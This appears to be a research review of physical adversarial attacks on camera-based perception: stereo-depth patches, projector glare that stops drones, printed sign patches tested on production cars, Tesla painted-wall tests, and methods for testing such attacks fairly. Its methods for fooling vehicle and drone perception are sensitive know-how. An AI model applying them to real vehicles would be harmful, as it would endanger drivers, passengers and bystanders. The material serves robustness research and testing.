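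Even the patches with gaps were weak at close range, and some worked only at certain angles. Xing and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to design the texture and the gaps together, aiming for a disparity of zero, which the formula turns into an infinite distance. Letting the gaps vary freely across the patch would have destroyed the repetition, so the optimiser shaped them inside one small tile and repeated it. The optimiser also pushed the tile towards large, smooth areas of pure black and white. The printed patch misled an Intel RealSense camera, on which the older repeated texture had failed.

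### Searching for patterns instead of pixels

Most earlier attacks on stereo models altered the left and right pictures separately. No real object can do that, because both cameras see the same surface. Liu and colleagues required each patch to appear in both pictures at the correct disparity, and to work in many different road scenes. They optimised patches against each of the four stages in nine models, then tried every patch on the other eight models, giving 72 model pairs per stage. Patches aimed at the features transferred poorly in 61 pairs, those aimed at the cost volume in 66, and those aimed at either of the last two stages in all 72.

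Their alternative, PatchHunter, varies a pattern's attributes instead of adjusting individual pixels. There are nine attributes, including shape, colour, brightness, orientation and blur, which give about 44,000 combinations. A reinforcement-learning program tries combinations and learns which do the most damage, without access to the model's gradients. When it could query the model under attack, its patches did at least as well as the best pixel-optimised ones made with full access to that model. They also transferred between some pairs of models where the older patches had always failed.

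The effective patterns all had many hollow areas, repeated blocks and crisp texture, and changing any one of these traits weakened the attack. They look a lot like the repeated pieces with gaps in *DepthVanish*, although the two groups found their patterns by different methods.

Liu and colleagues tested the patches in a driving simulator and on a ground vehicle with industrial stereo cameras. They count a pixel as wrong if its disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%. For the 12 cm camera pair above, an error of 3 pixels at 10 metres gives an estimate of 8 or 13.3 metres. In difficult conditions such as low light, over 40% of the pixels in a PatchHunter patch could be wrong, against almost none for the older patches. This per-pixel rate doesn't measure how often the vehicle would have braked or driven on.

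A pattern can also cover the whole object. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed a texture for an entire vehicle, using a renderer that draws it correctly for both cameras. They aimed to blend the vehicle into its background so that no obstacle stands out in the depth map.

### Two lights that look like one

A false match can also occur without repetition, if two different objects look alike and lie in plausible places. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) used two projectors, each shining mainly into one camera of a stereo pair. Each camera records one dominant glare, but from a different projector, and the software treats the two glares as one object.

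The software puts the false obstacle where the line from the left camera to the right-hand projector crosses the line from the right camera to the left-hand projector. This point is in front of the cameras and much closer to them than either projector. In one daytime demonstration with the projectors 7 metres away, a drone detected an obstacle at half a metre. A second version of the attack uses lens flare and relies on the software matching the faint green spot that each light leaves in each picture.

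The attack needed no knowledge of the depth software and no access to the camera images. It worked on two commercial stereo cameras and on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone, from up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres by day. The drone's obstacle avoidance overrides its pilot, so Zhou and colleagues could use errors in its depth map to stop it suddenly in flight or make it drift away.

When He and colleagues tested their scratched covers on a commercial stereo camera, a false light in one view could corrupt the combined depth estimate even though the other view was clean.

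### Fences, blinds and floor tiles

Ordinary objects can also cause this failure. Rampazzi gives the stripes of a fence as an example, and manufacturers have warned about such objects for years. Subaru's EyeSight is a driver-assistance system that uses a stereo camera. A Subaru manual on manuals.online lists difficult obstacles, including a fence, wall or shutter with "a uniform pattern (a striped pattern, brick, etc.)" or with no pattern. According to a Subaru quick guide, EyeSight may not recognise objects with regularly spaced patterns or horizontal lines.

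Those warnings are mainly about obstacles the system misses, while the Florida demonstration made an obstacle seem too close. A tie between possible matches can cause either error. RealSense lists airport poles, vertical blinds, ceiling pipes, floor drains and small floor tiles as indoor causes of false depth readings. The problem is common enough to have its own 14-page white paper, *Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel RealSense Depth Cameras D400 Series*, by Zhao, Nie and colleagues.

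### Breaking the tie

The Florida team developed two repairs. For classical algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing the wrong depth. For learned models, the team changed the models themselves so that they respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi prefers this to training on more examples of bad patterns, which would leave the cause in place. The team tested the repairs in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors at the university's test facility, but the announcement has no figures for these either.

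It also doesn't say what the repaired classical system does after it rejects a match. One long-established check compares the lowest matching cost with the second lowest and discards the pixel if they are too close. This prevents a false distance but leaves a hole in the depth map where the fence is. A robot that treats holes as free space would be no safer.

Another remedy is to give the cameras something unique to match. Many indoor stereo cameras project an infrared pattern onto the scene, which helps on blank and repetitive surfaces. According to *Active Stereo Without Pattern Projector* (2023), projection works only at short range and isn't suitable outdoors in sunlight. The paper's method instead uses software to draw a pattern into the two pictures, at positions calculated from a few distances that another sensor measured.

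A third camera can resolve the ambiguity by geometry alone. In the striped example, the original pair allowed distances of 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. If the third camera is 17 cm from the first, the matches between those two correspond to 34, 15.5, 10 and 7.4 metres. Only the true distance, 10 metres, is on both lists.

A model that estimates depth from one picture can also help, because it doesn't match points between images and so never has to choose between equally good matches. Kommersant's *Зрение без лидара* ("Vision without lidar") describes a training method, Un-ViTAStereo, that uses Depth Anything V2 in this way. The method keeps only the stereo matches that agree with the single-image model about what is nearer, and uses them to correct neighbouring matches. This should work well for a striped shutter. A mural could make the same check reject correct matches, because painted depth easily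 fools Depth Anything V2.

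## How are such scenes tested fairly?

If a car brakes once for a projected checkerboard, we know the failure is possible, but not how often it happens, from which positions, or whether a blank rectangle of light would have done the same. Bagley and colleagues complain that many physical tests of patches show little more than this. They say researchers often describe the outcome in words or present isolated successes, and that the success rates computed from video frames don't allow a fair comparison between patches.

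### Edited images, simulators and real objects

The easiest test is to paste the pattern into a photograph and run the model on the result. This omits the manufacturing and camera re-sampling steps in Wang and colleagues' formula. Software can squash the pattern to imitate a slanted view, but the pattern remains a flat overlay and may stay legible where a real print would be almost edge-on.

A simulator draws the whole scene in 3D, so a tester can repeat it exactly and change one thing at a time. But the simulator leaves out anything nobody modelled, which often includes lens flare, in-camera processing and the behaviour of ink. Yuan and Zhang add that a simulator's streets usually don't match any particular real street.

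Staged tests use real objects and real cameras, so they leave out very little of the physics. However, they leave out most of the possible conditions, because each photograph records only one position, distance and kind of light. Repeating the test from hundreds of positions is slow, and it can be dangerous with moving cars.

### A test, step by step

Suppose someone claims that a patch makes a model misread stop signs. A fair test might go like this:

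1. The tester writes down a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "this patch causes more misreadings than a meaningless print does".
2. The tester photographs the unaltered sign under every condition, because models also misread ordinary signs.
3. The tester repeats this with a control print of the same size, shape and average brightness, such as the patch's own pixels in scrambled order.
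4. The tester fixes the ranges of distance, angle and light in advance and tries every combination.
5. The tester repeats everything with several cameras and models, including some that the patch's designer never used.
6. Before the first trial, the tester decides what counts as a success: which wrong label, in how many frames, and whether the unit is a frame or an approach.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but covering part of a sign with a patch can cause errors regardless of what is printed on the patch. Shrestha and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report size-matched controls. Guo and colleagues' random coloured stripes were a control of this kind.

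Step 6 prevents testers from choosing which frames to report after seeing the results. The headline result for L-HAWK, the laser attack, covers only the best 50 consecutive frames, which can't be identified until the test is over.

The number of trials matters too. If a patch fails in all of $n$ independent trials, the highest true success rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, solves

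$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. A hundred frames from one video don't count as a hundred independent trials, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### An example grid

Take five distances, five angles and three lighting levels, which gives 75 combinations, and run ten trials in each. The numbers here are invented. At dusk, the model misreads the patched sign this many times out of ten:

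| Distance | 30° left | 15° left | Straight ahead | 15° right | 30° right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 m | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In sunshine and under cloud, the model misreads the patched sign only at 25 metres, again three times per cell. Across all conditions, it misreads the sign in 105 of 750 trials, so it is correct 86% of the time. But a car that approaches roughly straight on at dusk passes every time through the region where the model always misreads the sign. Whether the car then fails to stop depends on the rest of the vehicle. A tester who tried only that region would report a 100% success rate for the patch.

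Suppose the controls show that the model never misreads the unaltered sign, but misreads the sign with the scrambled print three times out of ten in every cell at 25 metres. That is 45 misreadings, or 6%. The patch's design then accounts for only 8 of the 14 percentage points, all from six cells. Without the scrambled print as a control, we would attribute all 14 to the design.

### Searching a renderer for failures

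A grid of test scenes soon becomes too large. Describing an object's position and rotation takes six numbers, and testing five values of each makes 15,625 combinations, before any change of light or background. Researchers therefore use a program to search for failures.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, changing only their pose. They first checked that the classifier could recognize rendered objects. In ordinary poses, it named 83.2% of the renderings correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. In random poses, it was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose was typically enough to cause an error.

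Random poses include overturned buses and objects very close to the camera or far away. Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider classifying objects in arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. But buses do overturn in the real world, and a car should not drive into one.

To steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label, they estimated how each pose number $w_i$ affected the error $L$ with respect to that label:

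$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

The program renders the object twice, once with $w_i$ slightly higher and once with it slightly lower, then takes a small step in the better direction. This method produced the intended label in 92% of attempts for the median target, compared with 78% for a random search.

One of the paper's best-known results shows why baselines matter. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet, an older classifier. But AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects, so the 99.9% is hardly evidence that errors transfer between the two models. The object detector YOLOv3 misclassified 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, and this figure also needs to be compared with its error rate on random poses.

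In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a more general search tool that lets a tester combine changes of pose, background, zoom, texture and more. The classifier ResNet-18 was generally good at recognising an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom in front of one sunlit mountain landscape. A tester who varied zoom and background separately would have missed this failure.

The tool also makes it easy to test guesses about why an error occurs. ResNet-18 did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible, so Leclerc and colleagues filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The label stayed the same for every mixture in only 20.7% of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. However, the classifier recognised this mug only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a white background, against 42.0% for ImageNet photographs of mugs.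 The comparison between liquids is still fair because nothing else changed, but the classifier's low accuracy on the mug in other scenes may partly reflect a poor 3D model.

### From single poses to regions

A tester with a real camera can't reproduce a pose to the exact degree. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore searched for whole regions of bad viewpoints. They photographed an object from 100 positions and trained a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that can draw the object from new positions. Then they looked for a distribution $p$ of viewpoints that solves

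$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

Here $v$ is a viewpoint, $R(v)$ the picture drawn from it, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the size of the error. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how spread out the viewpoints are, so a larger weight $\lambda$ favours a wider region. The method resembles expectation over transformation, except that the optimiser adjusts the viewpoints instead of the object. A wide region also helps because NeRF pictures contain small flaws, and a flaw is unlikely to fool the classifier from many directions.

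On 100 digital objects, ResNet-50 misclassified 19% of ordinary views, 54% of random views from the permitted range, and 98% of views from the centre of the region the search found. A large part of the errors therefore comes from unusual viewpoints in general, rather than from the search's specific choices.

Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from around the predicted viewpoints and took 100 frames of each. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven objects and none for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. The sample size is eight, because frames of the same object are not independent.

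ViewFool describes the bad viewpoints with a single bell-shaped distribution, but *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that an object can have several separate regions of bad viewpoints. Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a mixture of distributions to capture more of these regions in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023).

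A successor, described in *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), needs only one photograph. The researchers cut the object out of the picture, used a generative model to build a 3D version, turned it, and used another model to blend it back into the background. The generative model has to fill in the object's hidden side, and the search tends to exploit its errors. The researchers therefore trained a network to score how natural each picture looked, and made the search favour high scores.

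### Shaking the camera and turning the object

In *Catastrophic Child's Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues (2019) photographed objects with a drone instead of using a renderer or a printed pattern. The drone hovered at eight positions around each of 460 objects from 23 ImageNet classes and took 30 pictures at each position. The resulting 110,400 photographs show changes of pose between positions and only the slight movement and blur of camera shake within each position.

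A change of pose is a fair test only if people still recognise the object. The researchers checked this by showing online workers one picture for three quarters of a second, having them count coloured dots as a distraction, and then showing them a second picture for the same length of time. The workers judged that both pictures showed the same object in 91.6% of cases after camera shake, 81.5% after a change of pose, and 1.0% when the object was different. The researchers tested the networks only on pairs that the workers had judged to show the same object.

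Three ImageNet classifiers recognised an average of 73.7% of the shaken pictures and 47.2% of the turned ones. When Ho and colleagues picked the most damaging of five pictures, recognition fell to 51.3% and 33.0%. If each picture failed independently, the classifiers would recognise all five pictures in only about 22% of the shaken cases and 2% of the turned ones. The actual rates were much higher, so the errors cluster on particular objects, which is evidence that the failures are systematic. Bottles, lamps and bowls, which are fairly symmetrical, caused few errors, while telephones, radios and model trains caused many.

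Adding blurred or rotated copies to the training pictures barely helped. Training on drone photographs of other objects in all eight poses raised recognition to 87.1% and 79.1%, so the networks had failed mostly because they lacked such examples.

### Patches in reconstructed scenes

Yuan and Zhang try to combine the realism of a staged test with the control of a simulator. Their method, AdvScene, published in May 2026, has four stages:

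1. They photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs.
2. They pick one photograph, the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with an existing attack method.
3. They build the patch into the reconstruction. The program recolours blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones for fine detail, which have to stay close to the surface.
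4. They render the scene from thousands of viewpoints and record where the patch works.

The third stage is the hardest because only one picture shows what the patch should look like. A patch floating in front of the sign could match that picture perfectly but look wrong from every other viewpoint. The program therefore also checks other views and penalises any change outside the area the patch should cover.

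To validate the method, they printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs per scene. They then rendered each scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also pasted the patch onto the clean renderings as a flat overlay. The table gives the share of views in which a classifier produced the intended wrong label:

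| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
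| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All views | | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Close up and at a steep angle (third row), the real patch almost never worked, but the flat overlay predicted success in three views out of five. Tests on edited images can therefore greatly overstate the danger from a real patch.

The paper's headline figure is 99.3% agreement, which is 100% minus the difference between the two overall rates. Because those rates are averages, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. AdvScene's estimate is slightly too low in some rows and far too high beyond 3 metres, where even the flat overlay was more accurate. The figure is also based on rates, not on matching individual pictures, so the real and rendered patches could have succeeded in different views.

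Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 recordings of single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They tested 2,457 views per scene by varying nine camera settings one at a time, an approach that can't reveal combinations like the one 3DB found. Patches worked best near the anchor view. In the driving scenes, the region where a patch worked was lopsided because cars pass a sign on one side. This region also differed between two detectors that received the same views.

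They subtracted the failure rate in the clean scene from the rate with the patch to separate the patch's effect from ordinary errors. This covers step 2 of the test above but not step 3. Their default patch covers 20% of the object, so some of the remaining effect may come from hiding part of the object.

Without expectation over transformation, a patch had almost no effect away from its anchor view. Nearly all the benefit of this technique came from simulating geometric changes, such as rotation, perspective and scale, while simulating only blur, noise and compression achieved almost nothing. Favouring smooth patterns or printable colours made little difference, and neither did limiting the patch's strength. The result for printable colours is not very surprising, since these comparisons involved no printing.

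The driving results need the most caution. The method had proved accurate only within 3 metres, and cars usually have to read signs from much farther away. The validation also used a classifier, whereas the driving scenes tested detectors. The test did not include changes in weather, shadow, motion blur or sensor processing.

### Do simulated failures survive staging?

These studies report both a simulated and a staged error rate:

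| Study | Errors in simulation | Errors when staged |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zhang, patches in reconstructed scenes | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| The same patches as flat overlays | 51.7% | 45.3% |
| Ruan and colleagues, poses found by AdvDreamer | 100% | 48.7% |
| Shrestha and colleagues, printed decals | 12.1% | 0% (up to 13.3% plausible) |

The third row has by far the largest gap. AdvDreamer searched for pictures that fooled the classifier, and such a search tends to select poses where the rendering contains a misleading chance flaw. Those flaws were gone when the team restaged the poses with 12 real objects and filmed 3,807 frames. The errors on the restaged scenes aren't all due to the search. In a separate test on edited photographs, random poses alone caused a similar classifier to fail 37% of the time, but the team restaged no random poses for comparison.

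The images that ViewFool calls real seem to be renderings of the original digital objects, so comparing them with the NeRF pictures measures flaws in the NeRF and doesn't involve a camera. The error rate was 98% on the NeRF pictures and still 91% on the "real" images.

Leclerc and colleagues avoided much of the selection problem. For each object, they chose five simulated scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt all ten in a real room, using a phone app to match the positions. The classifier's real and simulated results matched in 85% of cases. Because the scenes were split evenly, a useless simulator would match about half the time, so 85% is good but far from perfect. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, probably because reflections are hard to simulate.

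Simulation can also rank designs in the wrong order. Woo and Lee's ground strips outperformed the roof patch in simulation but did worse than it on the street. Shrestha and colleagues consider a gap between simulation and reality more plausible for their decals because two independent studies suggest one. Any such gap could come from the simulated lighting and materials, the printer and its paper, or the difference between a toy car indoors and a real one outside.

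## Do these scenes defeat cars on the road?

Most staged tests run a research model on pictures from the researchers' own camera. Cars on sale today use networks that outsiders can't inspect, and their software combines many frames before displaying a sign or braking. The best evidence on such cars is in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four popular car models on the roof of a car park, and most of the attacks had no effect.

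### Thirty combinations on four cars

All four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to name them and call them C1 to C4. C1 displays stop signs to its driver, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both. The aim was to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from these displays with printed patches, using three methods that had already transferred between models in earlier studies:

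- RP2, a version of the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues for object detectors;
- SIB, from a 2019 study of attacks on object detectors;
- FTE, from a 2022 study that reported success against one unnamed car.

Nobody had released the code for these methods, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three after consulting the original researchers. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used each method to compute patches on two public detectors. This gave six patches for each sign, and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations. They drove past each patched sign three times, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons.

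| Car and sign | Keeps a detected sign in memory? | Patches that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the same methods had fooled unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. FTE had a success rate of 89.8% in its own paper but failed on every car.

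But two patches hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One of them used RP2, which had a transfer rate of only 18.9% in its original paper. An attack with a low transfer rate in the laboratory can therefore still work against a car that people can buy, though three runs are too few to show how reliably.

Three runs can't show much. At 95% confidence, three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The researchers already needed over two hours per car, and many more runs would have meant testing in different light. The overall pattern is better supported than any single cell because it rests on 90 runs. Their estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from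 each of four.

### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is that most of these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. They noticed that C2, C3 and C4 displayed a new speed limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, where the limit starts to apply, so the software had to be storing the sign until then.

To find out how long the cars remembered a sign, the researchers parked each one in front of a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded to the missing sign in every run, but C1 had no such memory. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

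This makes a sign much harder to hide. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect the sign as it approaches, and a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The chance that the patch works all ten times is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A poster that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so even with a 10% chance each time, it would succeed in $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of approaches.

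The paper generalises this to attacks that work better at some distances than at others:

$$P_{hide} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad P_{appear} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

- $d$ is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches.
- $f_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the patch hides the sign, and $g_i$ the share in which a false sign appears.
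- $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ the shortest time in which the software can detect a sign and store it.
- $d/(nvt)$ is then the number of chances to store the sign in each stretch.

The researchers applied the formula to printed patches that they had measured outdoors on research detectors, with full access to each detector:

| Method | Frames with the sign hidden | Weakest stretch | Estimated success per approach |
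|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

For false signs, by contrast, the success rate per frame understates how often the attack works over a whole approach. SIB's false stop sign worked only about a third as often per frame as its hiding patch, but the false sign's estimated success per approach was 87.6%. Improving the rate per frame can also add little per approach. One refinement raised a false sign's success rate by 22% per frame, but only from 98.2% to 100% per approach.

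The estimates depend heavily on $t$, and the experiments established only that one second is long enough. Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second to get 45.1% for SIB at 30 mph. For that case, the formula gives less than 0.1% if $t$ is 0.05 seconds and about 70% if it is one second.

The formula also gives some reason to doubt the rooftop results, because it makes a patch's success depend on the car's speed. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than 4. If the car has one chance to store the sign each second and a patch prevents this 90% of the time, the patch succeeds in about 9% of the slow approaches and two thirds of the fast ones. The researchers drove slowly for safety, but this may have made the signs harder to hide than in normal traffic.

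### Where the independence assumption is weak

The 35% in the example is calculated as if the result at each moment were independent of the others. But neighbouring moments share the same print, the same sunlight and nearly the same view, so a patch that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If a patch worked either throughout an approach or not at all, the one that hides the sign 90% of the time would succeed in 90% of approaches, and the false sign's success rate would fall from 65% to 10%. The real rates are presumably somewhere between these extremes.

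The results from the cars suggest that outcomes cluster strongly, at least from one run to the next. Each of the 30 combinations either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. A patch with an independent 35% chance of success on each run would give mixed results about two thirds of the time.

Sign memory also can't be the whole explanation, because C1, the only car without it, resisted all six patches, and C2, the only car to fail, has it. Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% probably arises because the original papers mostly averaged over frames, while the car tests counted approaches. When Wang and colleagues tried the three methods on six other research detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% per frame and an estimated 12.6% per approach, which is much closer to the 6.67% in the car tests.

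The researchers do not know why C2's stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They speculate that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or that the car may use an older network because new designs take years to reach production.

They also didn't test attacks that turn one sign into another, like the stop sign that Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier read as a speed limit. The outcome depends on whether a later detection replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, the detection on the farthest stretch determines the outcome. If it does, the detection on the nearest stretch determines the outcome for a speed-limit sign, while for a stop sign the driver might see the correct and incorrect signs alternate.

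### Earlier tests on single cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), at the car-electronics maker Harman International, were the first to report fooling a production car's sign reader. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, they altered speed-limit signs so that the changes could pass for wear or sun damage. They had no access to the car's software and expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool the car.

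To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the team displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from different positions. About 100 misled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views. The team chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size, and drove past them on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap.

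That is 40% of the signs that survived two rounds of selection, so it can't be compared directly with 6.67%. The two studies also define success differently. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car displayed the intended wrong limit or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, an outcome that surprised them. They counted a sign as a failure if the car displayed nothing, which was the definition of success in the roof tests.

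A year later, Ben Nassi and colleagues used light instead of print in *Phantom of the ADAS*. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance system, braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped for a stop sign that flashed very briefly within an advertisement on a digital billboard. Such a brief flash would not work for hiding a real sign, but a single detection may be enough to make the system register a sign that isn't there.

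Both studies showed that a production car could fail. Neither could show how many other cars would.

### The painted walls of March 2025

In the best-known test of this kind, shown on YouTube, former NASA engineer Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to match the road and sky behind it. George (2025) reports in *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall (Updated)* that the Tesla went straight through the wall, while a Lexus with lidar stopped. The Tesla relied on cameras alone, and painted depth easily fools networks that estimate distance from single images.

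Critics soon pointed out that Autopilot seemed to be off in parts of the test, that Rober had used several takes, and that Luminar, the lidar company that supplied the Lexus, promoted the result. Rober had also used Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system.

Later that month, another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD switched on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) describes several runs with each of two vehicles. The first, a Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer and FSD version 12.5.4.2, did not detect the wall, and Paul had to brake every time. The second, a Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13, displayed the wall on its screen early and stopped by itself.

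It is tempting to conclude that Tesla's newer hardware solved the problem, but Paul tested only two of the four combinations:

| | FSD 12 | FSD 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | Did not detect the wall (Model Y) | Not tested |
| Hardware 4 | Not tested | Stopped (Cybertruck) |

Hardware 4 has cameras that record more detail, and FSD 13 can process their video at full resolution. Either change could explain the difference, or the software may help only with the better cameras. A Cybertruck also differs from a Model Y in shape and camera placement. Testing both software versions on one Hardware 4 car, with the same wall and lighting, would have separated the effect of the software from that of the hardware.

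Paul judged the Model Y mostly by its screen, which may not show everything the driving software uses. He braked because the screen didn't show the wall, and he couldn't let the car continue because a truck stood behind the wall. When he crept forward, the wall appeared on the screen only when the car was almost touching it. Tangermann's *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall* quotes him as noticing the car's own shadow on the wall shortly before that. The shadow may have made the wall detectable, but one remark during one run is weak evidence.

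Neither George nor Dnistran mentions a run against an unpainted wall, so it is hard to know how much of the failure came from the painting. If the Model Y also failed to detect a blank sheet of foam, it would have a different and arguably worse problem.

In a later repeat that Notebookcheck covered, testers compared a 2022 Model Y on Hardware 3 with a 2024 Model Y on Hardware 4. The older car again failed to detect the wall. It had the latest software available for its hardware, whereas Paul's Model Y was one version behind, so a missed update probably doesn't explain his result. Using two Model Ys also removes most of the difference in shape. But each car ran the software made for its own hardware, so this comparison can't separate the effects of hardware and software either.

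All these runs predate FSD 15. According to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla's FSD v15 An 'Illustration' Of Head Start In Consumer Autonomy*, Tesla began releasing that version to selected customers in November 2026 and says it handles safety-critical situations 25 times better than the previous one. That figure doesn't refer to painted walls, and the failures of 2025 are poor evidence of how FSD 15 would respond to a painted wall.

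### Crashes with no adversary

Glare, fog and dust are much more common than painted walls. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla crashes in such conditions in October 2024, after four reports. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes and moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA now estimates that the case covers 3.2 million vehicles and is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

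Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras could no longer work properly and warn the driver. The regulator is investigating whether that software fails, not whether the cameras fail in glare, which nobody seriously disputes.

Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the car warned the driver late or not at all. According to NHTSA, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it in each of these crashes. Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

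In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more documents. It asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. Tesla has said publicly that "direct photon-counting", a new way of reading its sensors, eliminates the problem with glare. NHTSA asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

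Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' October overview, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, treats the investigation as still open and reports no outcome.

The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't show that the risk is negligible. It depends on what Tesla recorded, and NHTSA believes that gaps in the company's data may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance these cars drove on FSD in poor visibility.

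Newer versions may do better. AMCI Testing (2026), a firm that evaluates cars, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD 14.3.4 and found the system dramatically improved. The firm drove only in fair weather and left rain and fog for its next round of tests.

### How serious is the practical threat?

Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether these scenes defeat cars on the road. In a 2017 paper whose title begins *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples*, Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that a moving car views a sign from so many distances and angles that an altered sign would fool it only occasionally. Morgulis and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the view that physical attacks aren't feasible, and their own test track results are evidence against that view as a general claim.

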